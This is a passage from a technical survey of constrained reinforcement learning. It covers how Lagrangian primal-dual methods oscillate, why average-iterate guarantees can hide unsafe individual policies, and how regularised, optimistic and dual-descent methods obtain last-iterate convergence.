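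In the bridge problem, ξ = 1/2 and γ = 0, so both bounds equal 4/√T, or 0.04 after 10,000 rounds. The prescribed step sizes are α ≈ 1.39 and η = 0.01. Starting from p = 1/2 and λ = 0, the updates push p, the probability of taking the unsafe bridge, almost to 1 within a few rounds. It stays there for about 400 rounds while λ climbs to about 2. Then p drops almost to 0 for about 400 rounds while λ falls back to zero, and the cycle repeats. The average violation after 10,000 rounds is at most about 2/(0.01 × 10,000) = 0.02, half the guaranteed bound, but nearly every policy in the run takes either the safe bridge or the unsafe bridge almost always.

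A longer run does not improve the individual policies. For a million rounds, the theorem's value of η is 0.001, which tightens both bounds to 0.004 but lengthens each unsafe spell to about 4,000 rounds.

Ding and colleagues (2022) also show that training against a slightly stricter limit can bring the average violation down to zero. In the bridge problem, this would shift the average but would not remove the swings. They prove a weaker result for ordinary policy gradient, with errors that shrink only as T^(−1/4) and grow with the number of states and actions. That result also requires a starting policy that already earns at least the optimal reward. For neural networks, the 1/√T rate holds up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent the required policies.

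### Error cancellation

Suppose that the limit is 0.3 and training alternates between a policy with cost 0 and a policy with cost 0.6. The average cost is exactly 0.3, so the run passes, but half of the policies have twice the permitted cost. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this cancellation of errors and distinguish two ways of adding up violations:

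weak violation = Σ (J_C(π_t) − d)

strong violation = Σ max(0, J_C(π_t) − d)

Over 1,000 rounds of the alternating run, the weak violation is 0 and the strong violation is 500 × 0.3 = 150. The same distinction applies to reward, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best permitted policy, and this excess offsets other policies' shortfalls in the total.

A bound on strong violation, unlike a bound on weak violation, restricts how many policies can exceed the limit by a given amount. If the total strong violation over 1,000 policies is 10, at most 100 of them can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more.

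Efroni and colleagues studied agents that learn an unknown CMDP while acting in it. For algorithms that solve a linear programme in every episode, they proved that strong violation grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. For Lagrangian algorithms, they could prove this only for weak violation, and they left open whether these algorithms could achieve the stronger guarantee. They suspected that the gap was not just a weakness of their proof, because the underlying theory of gradient steps on the multiplier has the same limitation.

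Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, answered yes for a modified algorithm, which the section on learning from samples covers. They explain the practical difference with the example of a self-driving car, where driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for having hit a wall in the one before.

They also simulated the unmodified method on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the constraint conflict with the reward because a constraint drawn independently of the reward tends to be easy to satisfy, and then there is no oscillation. The unmodified method did better than the modified one on weak violation, but its policies kept breaking the limit throughout the simulation. A larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but not smaller. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that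 cancellation also occurs outside examples built by hand.

### Deploying a mixture

An average-iterate guarantee holds for a real policy, the mixture of the iterates. The most direct way to run the mixture is to draw one stored iterate for each episode, as in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019). *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) proves that when the draw is between two policies, the mixture's expected cost is the average of their expected costs, weighted by the probability of drawing each. The proof treats the draw as a coin toss, after which the episode runs exactly as it would under the chosen policy alone.

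Storing every iterate is often infeasible in deep reinforcement learning, as *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) points out. A language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 14 terabytes. Some algorithms can store less. The one in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) stores only the regression weights from each update and uses them to rebuild any past policy when it is needed for the mixture.

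The final mixture can also use far fewer policies. The weights need not be equal, and choosing them to maximise reward without exceeding the equal mixture's cost is a linear programme. With one safety constraint, this programme always has a solution that uses at most two policies. In the alternating run, one checkpoint with cost 0 and one with cost 0.6 are enough. However, engineers have to measure the reward and cost of every candidate accurately, or they will tend to pick checkpoints whose costs they have underestimated.

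A second approach is to average the iterates' occupancy measures and derive a single policy from the result. Efroni and colleagues give the standard formula, in which q(s, a) is the averaged frequency of taking action a in state s:

π(a|s) = q(s, a) / Σ_b q(s, b)

Averaging the action probabilities gives a different result. Suppose a walker can take either a road or a cliff path, and can walk or run on the cliff path. Running there costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Policy A takes the cliff path and walks. Policy B takes the road, but would run if it were on the cliff path. Both have cost 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that takes the cliff path half the time and runs on it half the time, with cost 1/4. Under the formula, the combined policy has cost 0, because only A visits the cliff path and A always walks there.

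The 2024 paper on the epigraph form argues that this distinction invalidates the results of several earlier papers, including *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. The objection is correct when action probabilities are averaged. But *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* draws one policy per episode, so costs average linearly and the objection does not undermine its bound on the mixture's cost.

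With one-turn responses there are no later states to visit, so the formula reduces to averaging the probability of each whole response:

π̄(y|x) = (1/T) Σ π_t(y|x)

Developers can reproduce this distribution by training a new model on samples from the mixture. For each prompt, they pick a checkpoint at random, generate a response with it, and add the pair to a dataset. They can collect these samples while the original model trains, so they don't need to keep the checkpoints. A model that fits the dataset perfectly has the mixture's distribution of responses and therefore its expected cost. Averaging the checkpoints' next-word probabilities at every position would not give this distribution, because a response is a sequence of choices, like the walker's.

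If the new model fits the mixture imperfectly and harm scores lie between 0 and 1, its expected harm score differs from the mixture's by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between their response distributions, averaged over prompts. A divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 0.1. That is large if the limit is strict, so developers would still have to measure the new model's expected harm score.

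Some methods average the multiplier instead of the policy, and a later section deals with them.

### Why averaging network weights is different

Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints produces a single network of the original size, which makes it look like a cheap way to get the mixture. A network with two parameters shows why it is not. Let the probability of taking the unsafe bridge be

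p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w₁w₂))

Suppose one checkpoint has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2, and another has w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 2. In both, the product is −4 and p is about 0.018, so a mixture of the two takes the unsafe bridge about 1.8% of the time. Averaging their parameters gives w₁ = w₂ = 0 and p = 0.5, which violates a limit of 0.3 that both checkpoints easily satisfy.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a policy has a single parameter z, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and two checkpoints have p = 0.6 and p = 0.001. Their mixture has p ≈ 0.3, but averaging z gives p ≈ 0.04. The averaged network is safer than the mixture and would earn much less from the unsafe bridge.

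The theorems about averages do not cover a network with averaged weights, because that network is a new policy. Ding and colleagues (2022) show with a small CMDP that the set of safe parameters can be non-convex, so the midpoint between two safe settings can be unsafe. Weight averaging approximates the mixture when the checkpoints are close together, because cost is then nearly linear in the parameters between them, but checkpoints from opposite ends of a large oscillation may be far apart.

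### When an average is good enough

Guarantees for averages need few assumptions. When costs are exact, the running-total inequality follows from the multiplier's update rule alone, and the reward bound also requires the Slater condition and a particular policy update. Last-iterate guarantees usually need more. Lu and colleagues compare nine earlier last-iterate guarantees for tabular policies, seven of which assume that an episode can start in any state. Some also cover only a single constraint, or require an inner loop that solves for the policy accurately before each multiplier step.

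Last-iterate guarantees can be much slower than average-iterate ones. The average-iterate theorem guarantees an error of ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², while Müller and colleagues' last-iterate theorem guarantees it after a number proportional to 1/ε¹⁰. For ε = 0.1, that means 100 and 10 billion rounds respectively, ignoring constant factors. These are upper bounds, so actual runs may converge much sooner.

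The mixture is also a reasonable policy when harm adds up linearly. If the cost is electricity and the limit applies to a fleet's total use, it makes no difference whether every machine uses 0.3 units or half use 0.6 and half use none. Ding and colleagues (2023) object that averages hide oscillation and so are a poor fit for safety-critical systems. Their objection is strongest when only one policy is deployed.

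Suppose a chatbot's cost is the probability of a harmful reply, and the stored policies have costs of 0 and 0.6, as before. If the company draws a policy for each of a million conversations, the number of harmful replies will almost certainly be within 2,000 of 300,000. If it draws once and uses that policy for every conversation, there will be either none or about 600,000. The expected number is the same in both cases, but if 600,000 harmful replies do more than twice the damage of 300,000, the average understates the risk of drawing once.

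Testing the drawn policy before release would catch the unsafe one. An average cost within the limit also guarantees that at least one iterate is within it, but that iterate may earn very little reward. In the bridge problem, the safe policies earn almost nothing, and only the mixture comes close to the best permitted reward.

The guarantee covers the expected cost of an iterate drawn at random, so it does not cover the expected cost of deploying the last one. Engineers may also choose when to stop training by watching the reward. In the bridge problem, reward and cost both equal p, so stopping when the reward peaks means releasing the policy that always takes the unsafe bridge.

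## Theorems about the last iterate: regularised and optimistic updates

A guarantee can cover the final policy only if the policy and multiplier move towards the saddle point instead of circling it. Regularisation and optimistic updates both modify the primal-dual method to achieve this. Regularisation adds curvature to both sides of the Lagrangian, which damps the oscillation. Optimistic updates change the direction of each step without changing the Lagrangian. The methods below update the policy and the multiplier together in every round, without first solving for the best policy at the current multiplier.

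### RPG-PD: curvature on both sides

In 2023 Ding and colleagues introduced the regularised policy gradient primal-dual method (RPG-PD). It replaces the Lagrangian with

L_τ(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + τH(π) + (τ/2)λ²

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a_t|s_t) over an episode. It is zero for a deterministic policy and largest for one that picks every action equally often. The policy maximises L_τ and the multiplier minimises it, so the entropy term rewards randomness and the squared term pulls the multiplier towards zero. The parameter τ > 0 sets the strength of both terms. For each τ, L_τ has exactly one saddle point, written (π_τ, λ_τ).

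Both updates use the same step size η:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s)^(1−ητ) · exp(η Q_t(s, a))

λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_t + η(J_C(π_t) − d)

Q_t(s, a) is the policy's expected reward minus λ times its expected cost after taking action a in state s, plus the entropy bonuses from later steps. The algorithm keeps λ between 0 and 1/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the Slater margin, and keeps every action's probability above a small floor so that −log π stays bounded. With τ = 0, these are the natural-gradient updates of the previous section. With τ > 0, the exponent 1 − ητ makes the policy slightly more random in each round, and the same factor shrinks λ.

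The convergence proof follows one number, the distance to the regularised saddle point:

Φ_t = KL_t + ½(λ_t − λ_τ)²

KL_t is the KL divergence between π_τ and π_t in each state, weighted by how often π_τ visits that state. The policy's update limits how much better π_τ would do than π_t at the current price. The multiplier's update limits how much λ_τ would gain over λ_t against the current policy. Added together, these two gains equal L_τ(π_τ, λ_t) − L_τ(π_t, λ_τ), which is never negative because neither side can gain by leaving a saddle point alone. That leaves

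Φ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)Φ_t + η²B

where B depends on the size of the rewards, the cap on λ and the floor on probabilities. If τ = 0, nothing in this bound shrinks and the distance may grow in every round, as it does in the outward spiral. If τ > 0, the first term removes a fraction ητ of the distance and the second adds a fixed amount. The two balance at Φ = ηB/τ, so the pair comes at least that close to the regularised saddle point and stays there.

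### What the added terms cost

The regularised saddle point is not the original one. At the saddle point the multiplier stays constant, and setting λ_{t+1} = λ_t in its update gives

J_C(π_τ) − d = τλ_τ

This holds whenever λ_τ lies between zero and the cap. An unregularised multiplier keeps a running total of past violations, so it can stay constant at a positive value only if the cost equals the limit. RPG-PD's multiplier shrinks by a fraction ητ each round, and only continued violation can offset this. So if λ_τ is positive, the policy at the regularised saddle point exceeds the limit.

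In the bridge problem with τ = 0.1, the regularised saddle point is p ≈ 0.596 and λ ≈ 0.96. The method therefore settles on a policy that earns more than the best permitted policy because it exceeds the limit of 0.5 by about 0.096. With τ = 0.01, it settles at p ≈ 0.51. In general, the regularised policy can also earn less than the optimum, by at most τH(π_τ) ≤ τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

A smaller τ reduces this bias but also weakens the damping. Near the saddle point of the bridge problem, with the best step size for each τ, the distance shrinks by about 2% per round when τ = 0.1 and by about 0.02% when τ = 0.01, so reducing the bias tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

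### Trading τ against the step size

For a general CMDP, the bound on Φ leads to a much slower rate. The proof converts distance into reward and cost through Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability:

|J(π_τ) − J(π_t)| ≤ √(2KL_t)/(1 − γ)²

An error of ε in reward or cost therefore requires a distance of about ε². Ignoring constants, three conditions follow:

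- The resting distance η/τ must be at most ε².
- The bias, which is proportional to τ, must be at most ε.
- The number of rounds must be at least about 1/(ητ), so that the initial distance has time to fade.

Ding and colleagues choose τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴, so the number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, that is a million rounds, ignoring these factors and constants.

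RPG-PD's choice of τ makes the bias smaller than necessary, because the second condition already holds with τ proportional to ε. Then η can be proportional to ε³, and the same bound on Φ gives 1/ε⁴ rounds, or 10,000 for ε = 0.1. PDR-ANPG, a later method described below, uses this choice. RPG-PD's slow rate is therefore partly due to its tuning rather than to regularisation. The bridge problem needs only about 1/ε² rounds, which suggests that the general bound is loose for easy problems.

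### Optimistic updates and ReLOAD

An optimistic update avoids the bias by keeping the original saddle point. It replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which is the current gradient plus its latest change. In the bridge problem, with u = p − 1/2 and v = λ − 1 as before, the updates become

u_{t+1} = u_t − η(2v_t − v_{t−1})

v_{t+1} = v_t + η(2u_t − u_{t−1})

A plain step follows the tangent to the circle around the saddle point. As the pair moves round, the tangent rotates, and the change in its direction points towards the centre, so adding that change to the step bends the path inward. With η = 0.1, each turn then brings the pair about 27% closer to the saddle point, while plain updates take it 37% further away. With η = 0.01, each turn takes ten times as many steps and brings the pair only about 3% closer.

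*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) applies this idea to constrained reinforcement learning. It proves that for some problems the updates don't converge if only one player is optimistic, whichever player it is. Engineers therefore can't rely on making only the multiplier optimistic, which would have let them train the policy with any standard algorithm. In the bridge problem, with only the multiplier optimistic and η = 0.1, the pair drifts outward by about 0.3% per turn, which is close to the endless circling of alternating updates.

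ReLOAD represents the policy by its occupancy measure, which makes the Lagrangian bilinear. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that optimistic updates converge to a saddle point if the step size stays below about 1/(2L), where L bounds how fast the gradients can change. Their proof also allows different distance measures for the policy and the multipliers, which is useful because KL divergence suits probabilities and Euclidean distance suits multipliers.

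The guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not bound the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. It can hold even if violations are still large after a million rounds. Moskovitz and colleagues also prove a linear rate, but only for problems with curvature, which the Lagrangian of an ordinary CMDP lacks. When Ding and colleagues compare methods, they list no convergence result for the version of ReLOAD that updates policies directly.

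The experiments show why the last iterate matters in larger problems. In one, a simulated walker has to walk while keeping its height below a limit. With standard gradient updates, the walker switches between walking normally and lying on the ground within a single training run, and training often ends in one of these extremes. The learning curve still looks stable when averaged over several runs, because oscillations that are out of step cancel. A smooth published curve is therefore weak evidence that any one run settled.

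The difficulty of the problem also depends on the height limit. At 0.1 and 1.0, the ends of the range tested, one goal dominates and the solution is close to an unconstrained one. The problem is harder at intermediate limits, where the walker must give up some reward to meet the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues report that ReLOAD converged in the last iterate in small tabular problems and in control tasks with neural networks, where it also improved strong baseline algorithms.

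### Why results for convex games do not carry over

Theorems about optimistic updates in bilinear games predate these papers. They apply almost directly to CMDPs when the variables are occupancy measures, and Ding and colleagues use them to obtain a linear convergence rate for a method they call OPD. But OPD must store and update a number for every state-action pair, and its gradients involve the transition probabilities. Most reinforcement learning algorithms adjust action probabilities instead, and two properties that the proofs rely on no longer hold in that case.

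The first is concavity. Suppose an agent passes a first gate with probability p and then a second gate with probability q, and earns 1 if it passes both. Its expected reward is pq. The policy p = q = 1 earns 1 and the policy p = q = 0 earns 0, for an average of 1/2, but the policy halfway between them earns only 1/4. A concave function's value at the halfway point would be at least the average, so the expected reward is not concave in (p, q).

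The second is a policy that is optimal from every state. Proofs that solve each state as a separate small game require such a policy. In the two-state example with discount factor 1/4, the best policy in the left state is always to stay if every episode starts there, but always to go right if only two thirds of episodes do. Solving the left state by itself would give "always stay" whatever the mix of starting states.

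The proofs for RPG-PD and its optimistic counterpart rely on an exact identity instead of concavity. For any two policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d′(s) Σ_a (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q(s, a)

where d′(s) is the share of time π′ spends in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of action a under π. The right-hand side is linear in the differences between action probabilities, as it would be in a bilinear game, provided that the visits of π′ supply the weights. Taking an optimal policy as π′ keeps the weights fixed throughout training. This is why the distance Φ_t weights each state by how often π_τ visits it. The weights also depend on where episodes start, so the proof never needs a policy that is optimal from every state.

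### OPG-PD: a predicted step and a corrected step

The optimistic policy gradient primal-dual method (OPG-PD) from the same paper keeps two policies, π_t and π̂_t, and two multipliers, λ_t and λ̂_t. Each round goes as follows:

1. Starting from π̂_t and λ̂_t, take a step using the gradients at the previous prediction, (π_{t−1}, λ_{t−1}). The result is the new prediction, (π_t, λ_t).
2. Return to π̂_t and λ̂_t, and take a step from there using the gradients at the new prediction. The result is the corrected pair, (π̂_{t+1}, λ̂_{t+1}).

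After each step, the algorithm projects the action probabilities back onto valid distributions and the multiplier back into its permitted range. When these projections change nothing, the two steps combine into the rule used above, which uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

Ding and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the corrected pair and the set of saddle points is at most

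(1/(1 + C))^t

after t rounds, for a constant C > 0. This is a linear rate. The reward shortfall and the violation of the corrected policy π̂_t fall below ε after a number of rounds proportional to log²(1/ε), compared with 1/ε⁶ for RPG-PD. The theorem assumes that all optimal policies visit the states equally often and that an episode can start in any state. A robot that always starts from the same position does not satisfy the second assumption.

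The size of C decides whether the rate means anything in practice. Apart from a ceiling that rarely matters, it is

C = 7η²(1 − γ)² K² ρ_min / (36κ²)

with K = c·ρ_min / (2√(|S||A|) · (1 + 1/((1 − γ)ξ)))

Here ρ_min is the probability that an episode starts in the least likely starting state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and κ is at least 1/(1 − γ) and grows if some policy visits a state much more often than episodes start there. The number c depends on the geometry of the problem, and the theorem gives no value for it. The step size η can be at most (1 − γ)³/(4|A|), and other conditions may lower this limit.

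Suppose a small problem has ten equally likely starting states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1. If c = 1, κ takes its smallest possible value of 10, and η takes the largest value this condition allows, 0.000125, then C is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and the bound takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ rounds to halve. RPG-PD's bound has a far slower nominal rate, but it depends only logarithmically on the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. RPG-PD's theorem may therefore guarantee any realistic accuracy in fewer rounds.

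The simulation results look much better than the bound. Ding and colleagues ran OPG-PD with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. In all three cases, the distance to an optimal policy fell by a steady factor each round, and it fell fastest at 0.2. That step size is above the theorem's limit of (1 − γ)³/(4|A|), which is at most 0.125 for any discount factor when there are two or more actions. The theorem's constants are therefore a poor guide to choosing a step size.

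A second simulation compared four methods at η = 0.1. The unregularised natural-gradient method oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. RPG-PD, with τ = 0.08, oscillated at first and then settled at slightly less than the maximum reward. OPG-PD hardly oscillated and reached the maximum. A PID controller for the multiplier, covered in a later section, was also steady but obtained much less reward. RPG-PD and OPG-PD both met the constraint at the end. A positive multiplier at the regularised saddle point implies a violation of τλ_τ, so for RPG-PD either the entropy term had pushed the policy far enough inside the limit for the multiplier to fall to zero, or the remaining violation was too small to notice. The same τ could leave a visible violation in a problem with a larger multiplier.

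### Policies with parameters: C-PG

*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) extends last-iterate guarantees to continuous states and actions, several constraints and a wide range of parameterised policies. Its algorithm, C-PG, regularises only the multiplier, with a term (ω/2)λ². Each iteration updates the policy first, then updates the multiplier using the new policy's cost, with a separate step size for each update.

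For a fixed policy, the regularised multiplier has an exact best value:

λ = max(0, J_C(π) − d)/ω

Substituting this into the Lagrangian leaves the policy to maximise

J_R(π) − (1/(2ω)) · max(0, J_C(π) − d)²

C-PG's regularised problem is therefore a penalty problem, in which the marginal penalty starts at zero and rises steadily with the violation. In the bridge problem its solution is p = 1/2 + ω, which exceeds the limit by ω. Platt and Barr also used a squared penalty, but they added it to an ordinary multiplier, which still forced the violation to zero. C-PG's penalty replaces the multiplier, so some violation remains.

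The analysis makes two assumptions about the policy class. First, the class must contain a saddle point, which rules out, for example, a class of deterministic policies for the bridge problem. Second, the gradient must reveal how far a policy is from the best one at the current price. For policy parameters θ, a multiplier λ and an exponent ψ between 1 and 2, the condition is

‖∇L(θ, λ)‖^ψ ≥ α(max L(·, λ) − L(θ, λ)) − β

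The constant β reflects the limitations of the policy class. If β = 0, a zero gradient means that the policy is optimal for the current Lagrange multiplier, so training cannot stop at a bad local optimum. If β > 0, training can stop at a policy up to β/α below the best.

The condition depends on which policies the class contains and how they are parameterised. In the bridge problem, it holds with ψ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0 if the parameter is p itself. If the parameter is the logit of p, the gradient contains a factor of p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. The gradient is therefore almost zero for a policy that almost always takes the safe bridge, even when the unsafe bridge is worth much more, so the condition cannot hold with β = 0 unless the logit is bounded.

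One version of C-PG draws the policy's parameters at random from a learned distribution (a hyperpolicy) instead of choosing actions at random. The constraint then limits the expected cost over the draw of parameters. A last-iterate guarantee for the hyperpolicy covers the average cost of the policies it generates, so if a company draws one set of parameters and deploys it, that policy may still exceed the limit, just as a single checkpoint from a mixture may.

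### How approximation error enters: PDR-ANPG

*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2026) adapts RPG-PD's regularised Lagrangian to parameterised policies learned from samples. Its algorithm, PDR-ANPG, updates the policy and multiplier together. The inner loop only estimates the natural-gradient direction and does not solve for the best policy. This estimate requires restarting episodes from a chosen state with each possible action, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

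The quantity ε_bias measures how well the policy's parameters can express the improvements that training needs. A natural-gradient step amounts to a regression that predicts each action's advantage from the derivatives of log π. The mean squared error of that prediction, over the states and actions that the regularised optimal policy visits, must be at most ε_bias. It is zero if the policy has a separate parameter for every state-action pair. The distance to the regularised saddle point then obeys

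Φ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)Φ_t + η√ε_bias + sampling terms

This is RPG-PD's inequality with an extra term. The extra term is proportional to η, as is the shrinkage, so a smaller step size cannot remove it. It leaves a resting distance of √ε_bias/τ. Taking the square root to convert distance into reward and cost gives an error of ε_bias^(1/4)/√τ, and the regularisation adds a bias proportional to τ. The two are equal at τ = ε_bias^(1/6), so Mondal and Aggarwal obtain a final error proportional to

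ε + ε_bias^(1/6)

Because of the sixth root, ε_bias must be very small. Ignoring constants, it must be at most one in a million for an error of 0.1, and one in a trillion for an error of 0.01. Mondal and Aggarwal cite, as an example, a bound on the approximation error of two-layer neural networks that shrinks as the network's width to the power −1/8. Under that bound, guaranteeing one in a million would take a width of 10⁴⁸. Real networks may fit far better than the bound guarantees, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

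When ε_bias is zero, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴. When ε_bias is positive, the number is proportional to 1/ε² for small ε, but the final error stops decreasing at ε_bias^(1/6) however many samples the algorithm uses.

The theorem makes two further assumptions about the policy class. The derivatives of log π must be bounded and change smoothly, which holds for many networks with bounded parameters. The Fisher matrix, which measures how much each parameter change affects the action probabilities, must also have all its eigenvalues above a fixed positive number. Mondal and Aggarwal note that softmax policies can fail this condition when they are nearly deterministic.

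This condition matters because optimal constrained policies are often deterministic in all but one state. Suppose a policy in a one-state problem chooses between two actions through a single logit, and one action is worth 1 more than the other at the current Lagrange multiplier. With τ = 0.1, the regularised optimum takes the worse action with probability p = 0.000045. The Fisher matrix is the single number p(1 − p), which is almost equal to p. Halving τ reduces it to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In the 1/ε⁴ rate, the lower bound on the eigenvalues is a constant, but higher accuracy requires a smaller τ, which can make that bound shrink exponentially. Bounding the logits keeps the eigenvalues away from zero but also prevents the policy from becoming nearly deterministic, so it may raise ε_bias.

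The guarantee also limits the expected violation over the randomness of training, and Mondal and Aggarwal leave a high-probability bound to future work. The theorem as stated would allow very safe runs to offset unsafe ones, but the proof rules this out because it bounds each run's violation by a nonnegative quantity and then averages that quantity. If the resulting bound is 0.01, at most one run in ten can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more.

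### Tightening the limit

All of these theorems allow the final policy to violate the constraint by a small amount ε, which training against a stricter limit can remove. Suppose the algorithm uses d − δ in place of d, and its last policy satisfies J_C(π_T) ≤ (d − δ) + ε. If δ ≥ ε, then J_C(π_T) ≤ d, so the last policy satisfies the original constraint.

The loss of reward is at most proportional to δ. Let π̄ be the Slater policy, whose cost is at most d − ξ, and suppose that δ is smaller than ξ. A policy that follows π̄ in a fraction δ/ξ of episodes and the optimal policy π⋆ in the rest has a cost of at most d − δ. It therefore satisfies the stricter limit, and its reward falls short of the optimum by

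(δ/ξ) · (J_R(π⋆) − J_R(π̄))

The best policy under the stricter limit does at least as well. In the bridge problem, a margin of 0.05 lowers the best reward from 0.5 to 0.45, which is exactly the loss in the formula.

When regularisation causes the violation, tightening the limit can cancel the bias. In the bridge problem with τ = 0.1, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the regularised saddle point to p = 1/2 and λ = 1, the exact solution of the original problem. The policy there exceeds the stricter limit by τλ = 0.1, which equals the margin. The entropy term has no effect because entropy is already at its maximum, but in most problems it would still shift the policy. C-PG has no entropy term, so a margin of ω times the optimal multiplier places its regularised saddle point at the original one. That multiplier is not known in advance, but engineers can estimate it from a run that has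 settled.

Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable fixed margin exists for both RPG-PD and OPG-PD when ε is small enough, and Mondal and Aggarwal note that the same approach works for PDR-ANPG. A margin of δ also makes the problem harder because it reduces the Slater margin from ξ to ξ − δ. The multiplier may then have to rise higher, and the constants in the error bound grow. With δ = ξ/2, for example, the upper bound on the optimal multiplier doubles. If no policy can satisfy the original limit with much slack, a useful margin may be impossible.

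Because the constants in these theorems are large or unknown, engineers would have to choose the margin δ by measuring the final policy's cost and increasing δ if that cost is too high. This works only if the policy has settled, because a stricter limit does not stop an oscillation. A fixed margin also gives up some reward permanently, and a later section describes margins that shrink as the algorithm learns more about its environment.

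## Theorems about the last iterate: solving for the multiplier first

Dual descent treats the multiplier as the main unknown. It trains a policy almost to the optimum for the current multiplier, measures that policy's cost, adjusts the multiplier and repeats. Without modification, this fails on the bridge problem because the best policy jumps from always unsafe to always safe as λ passes 1. Adding an entropy term to the policy's objective removes the jump.

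### Smoothing the dual function

For a fixed λ, let π_λ be the policy that maximises the Lagrangian plus entropy, and let D(λ) be the maximum:

D(λ) = max over π of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + τH(π)

D is the dual function. With τ > 0, each λ has a single best policy, and the slope of D at λ is d − J_C(π_λ), that policy's constraint gap. A small change in λ also changes the best policy, but this barely affects the maximum, because π_λ is already at the top of its objective. A downhill step on D is therefore

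λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η(J_C(π_λ) − d)), with π_λ the best policy for λ_t

This is the multiplier update of the basic loop, except that the cost comes from the best policy for λ_t.

Lu and colleagues use the bridge problem with a limit of 0.3, up to relabelling, as a test. Without entropy, D falls by 0.7 per unit of λ until λ = 1 and then rises by 0.3 per unit, with a kink in between. With entropy, the best policy takes the unsafe bridge with probability

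p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ))

and the slope of D changes by at most 1/(4τ) per unit of λ. A function whose slope changes at a bounded rate is called smooth. Downhill steps on this one settle for any step size η below 8τ.

The entropy term does not loosen the constraint. If λ settles at a positive value, the slope of D is zero there, so the policy's cost equals the limit. RPG-PD's remaining constraint violation came from its squared-multiplier term. As in RPG-PD, the entropy term can reduce reward.

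### From a good multiplier to a good policy

A nearly optimal multiplier is useful only if its policy is nearly optimal too. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, prove this for the regularised problem with an inequality of the form

D(λ) − D(λ⋆) ≥ (constant) · τν · ‖π_λ − π⋆‖²

where ν is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. If D is within ε of its minimum, the policy's error is at most proportional to √ε, and so are its reward shortfall and its violation.

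The inequality is useless if ν = 0, so the proof needs a coverage assumption. The usual one, which OPG-PD's theorem also uses, is that every state has some chance of being the starting state, so every policy has some chance of visiting every state. Engineers can start a simulated robot anywhere, but a policy that meets the limit on average over random starts may break it when the real robot always starts from its charging dock. The guaranteed value of ν also shrinks as the number of states grows. With a million equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, it is only 10⁻⁸.

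Ying and colleagues find the multiplier with Nesterov acceleration, which takes each step from a point extrapolated from the last two iterates. The error in D then shrinks as 1/T² over T rounds, so the policy's error shrinks as 1/T. An inner loop of natural-gradient steps solves for the policy in each round, and a final run of the same solver produces the policy to deploy. Solving the original problem requires τ to be proportional to ε, which raises the total to about 1/ε² policy steps.

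The search is much easier with a single constraint, because λ is too low exactly when the cost of its best policy exceeds the limit. Ying and colleagues use this test to repeatedly halve the interval containing λ, which takes only about log²(1/ε) steps. In the bridge problem with limit 0.3 and τ = 0.01, halving the range from 0 to 2 thirteen times brings the cost to within 0.01 of the limit.

*Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to several constraints. The algorithm keeps a region that should contain the best multipliers, tests a central point and uses the constraint gaps there to cut away part of the region. The number of cuts grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints and only logarithmically in 1/ε. The bound contains a factor 1/ζ, where ζ is a setting of the cutting method. The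 theory requires ζ to be about 10⁻⁷, which makes this factor about ten million, although Gladin and colleagues say 0.1 usually works in practice.

Gladin and colleagues mainly compare their method with AR-CPO, from *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021), which accelerates the multiplier's updates and needs about 1/ε steps. They note that AR-CPO can formally produce its final policy only when states and actions are finite, because it computes visit frequencies for every state-action pair. Their own method produces its final policy by calling the policy solver once more. They tested both with neural-network policies on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that must swing its tip up to a given height, with two added constraints. The cutting method earned more total reward at a similar speed. In a second test, with discounted rewards and costs, it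 also converged faster, using 40 policy steps per multiplier update. AR-CPO did best with one step, so a more accurate inner solution does not help every algorithm.

### Removing the inner loop

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent and ask how much of the inner loop it needs. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Starting from the previous policy, take K entropy-regularised natural-gradient steps on reward minus λ_t times cost.
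2. Measure the new policy's cost J_C(π_t).
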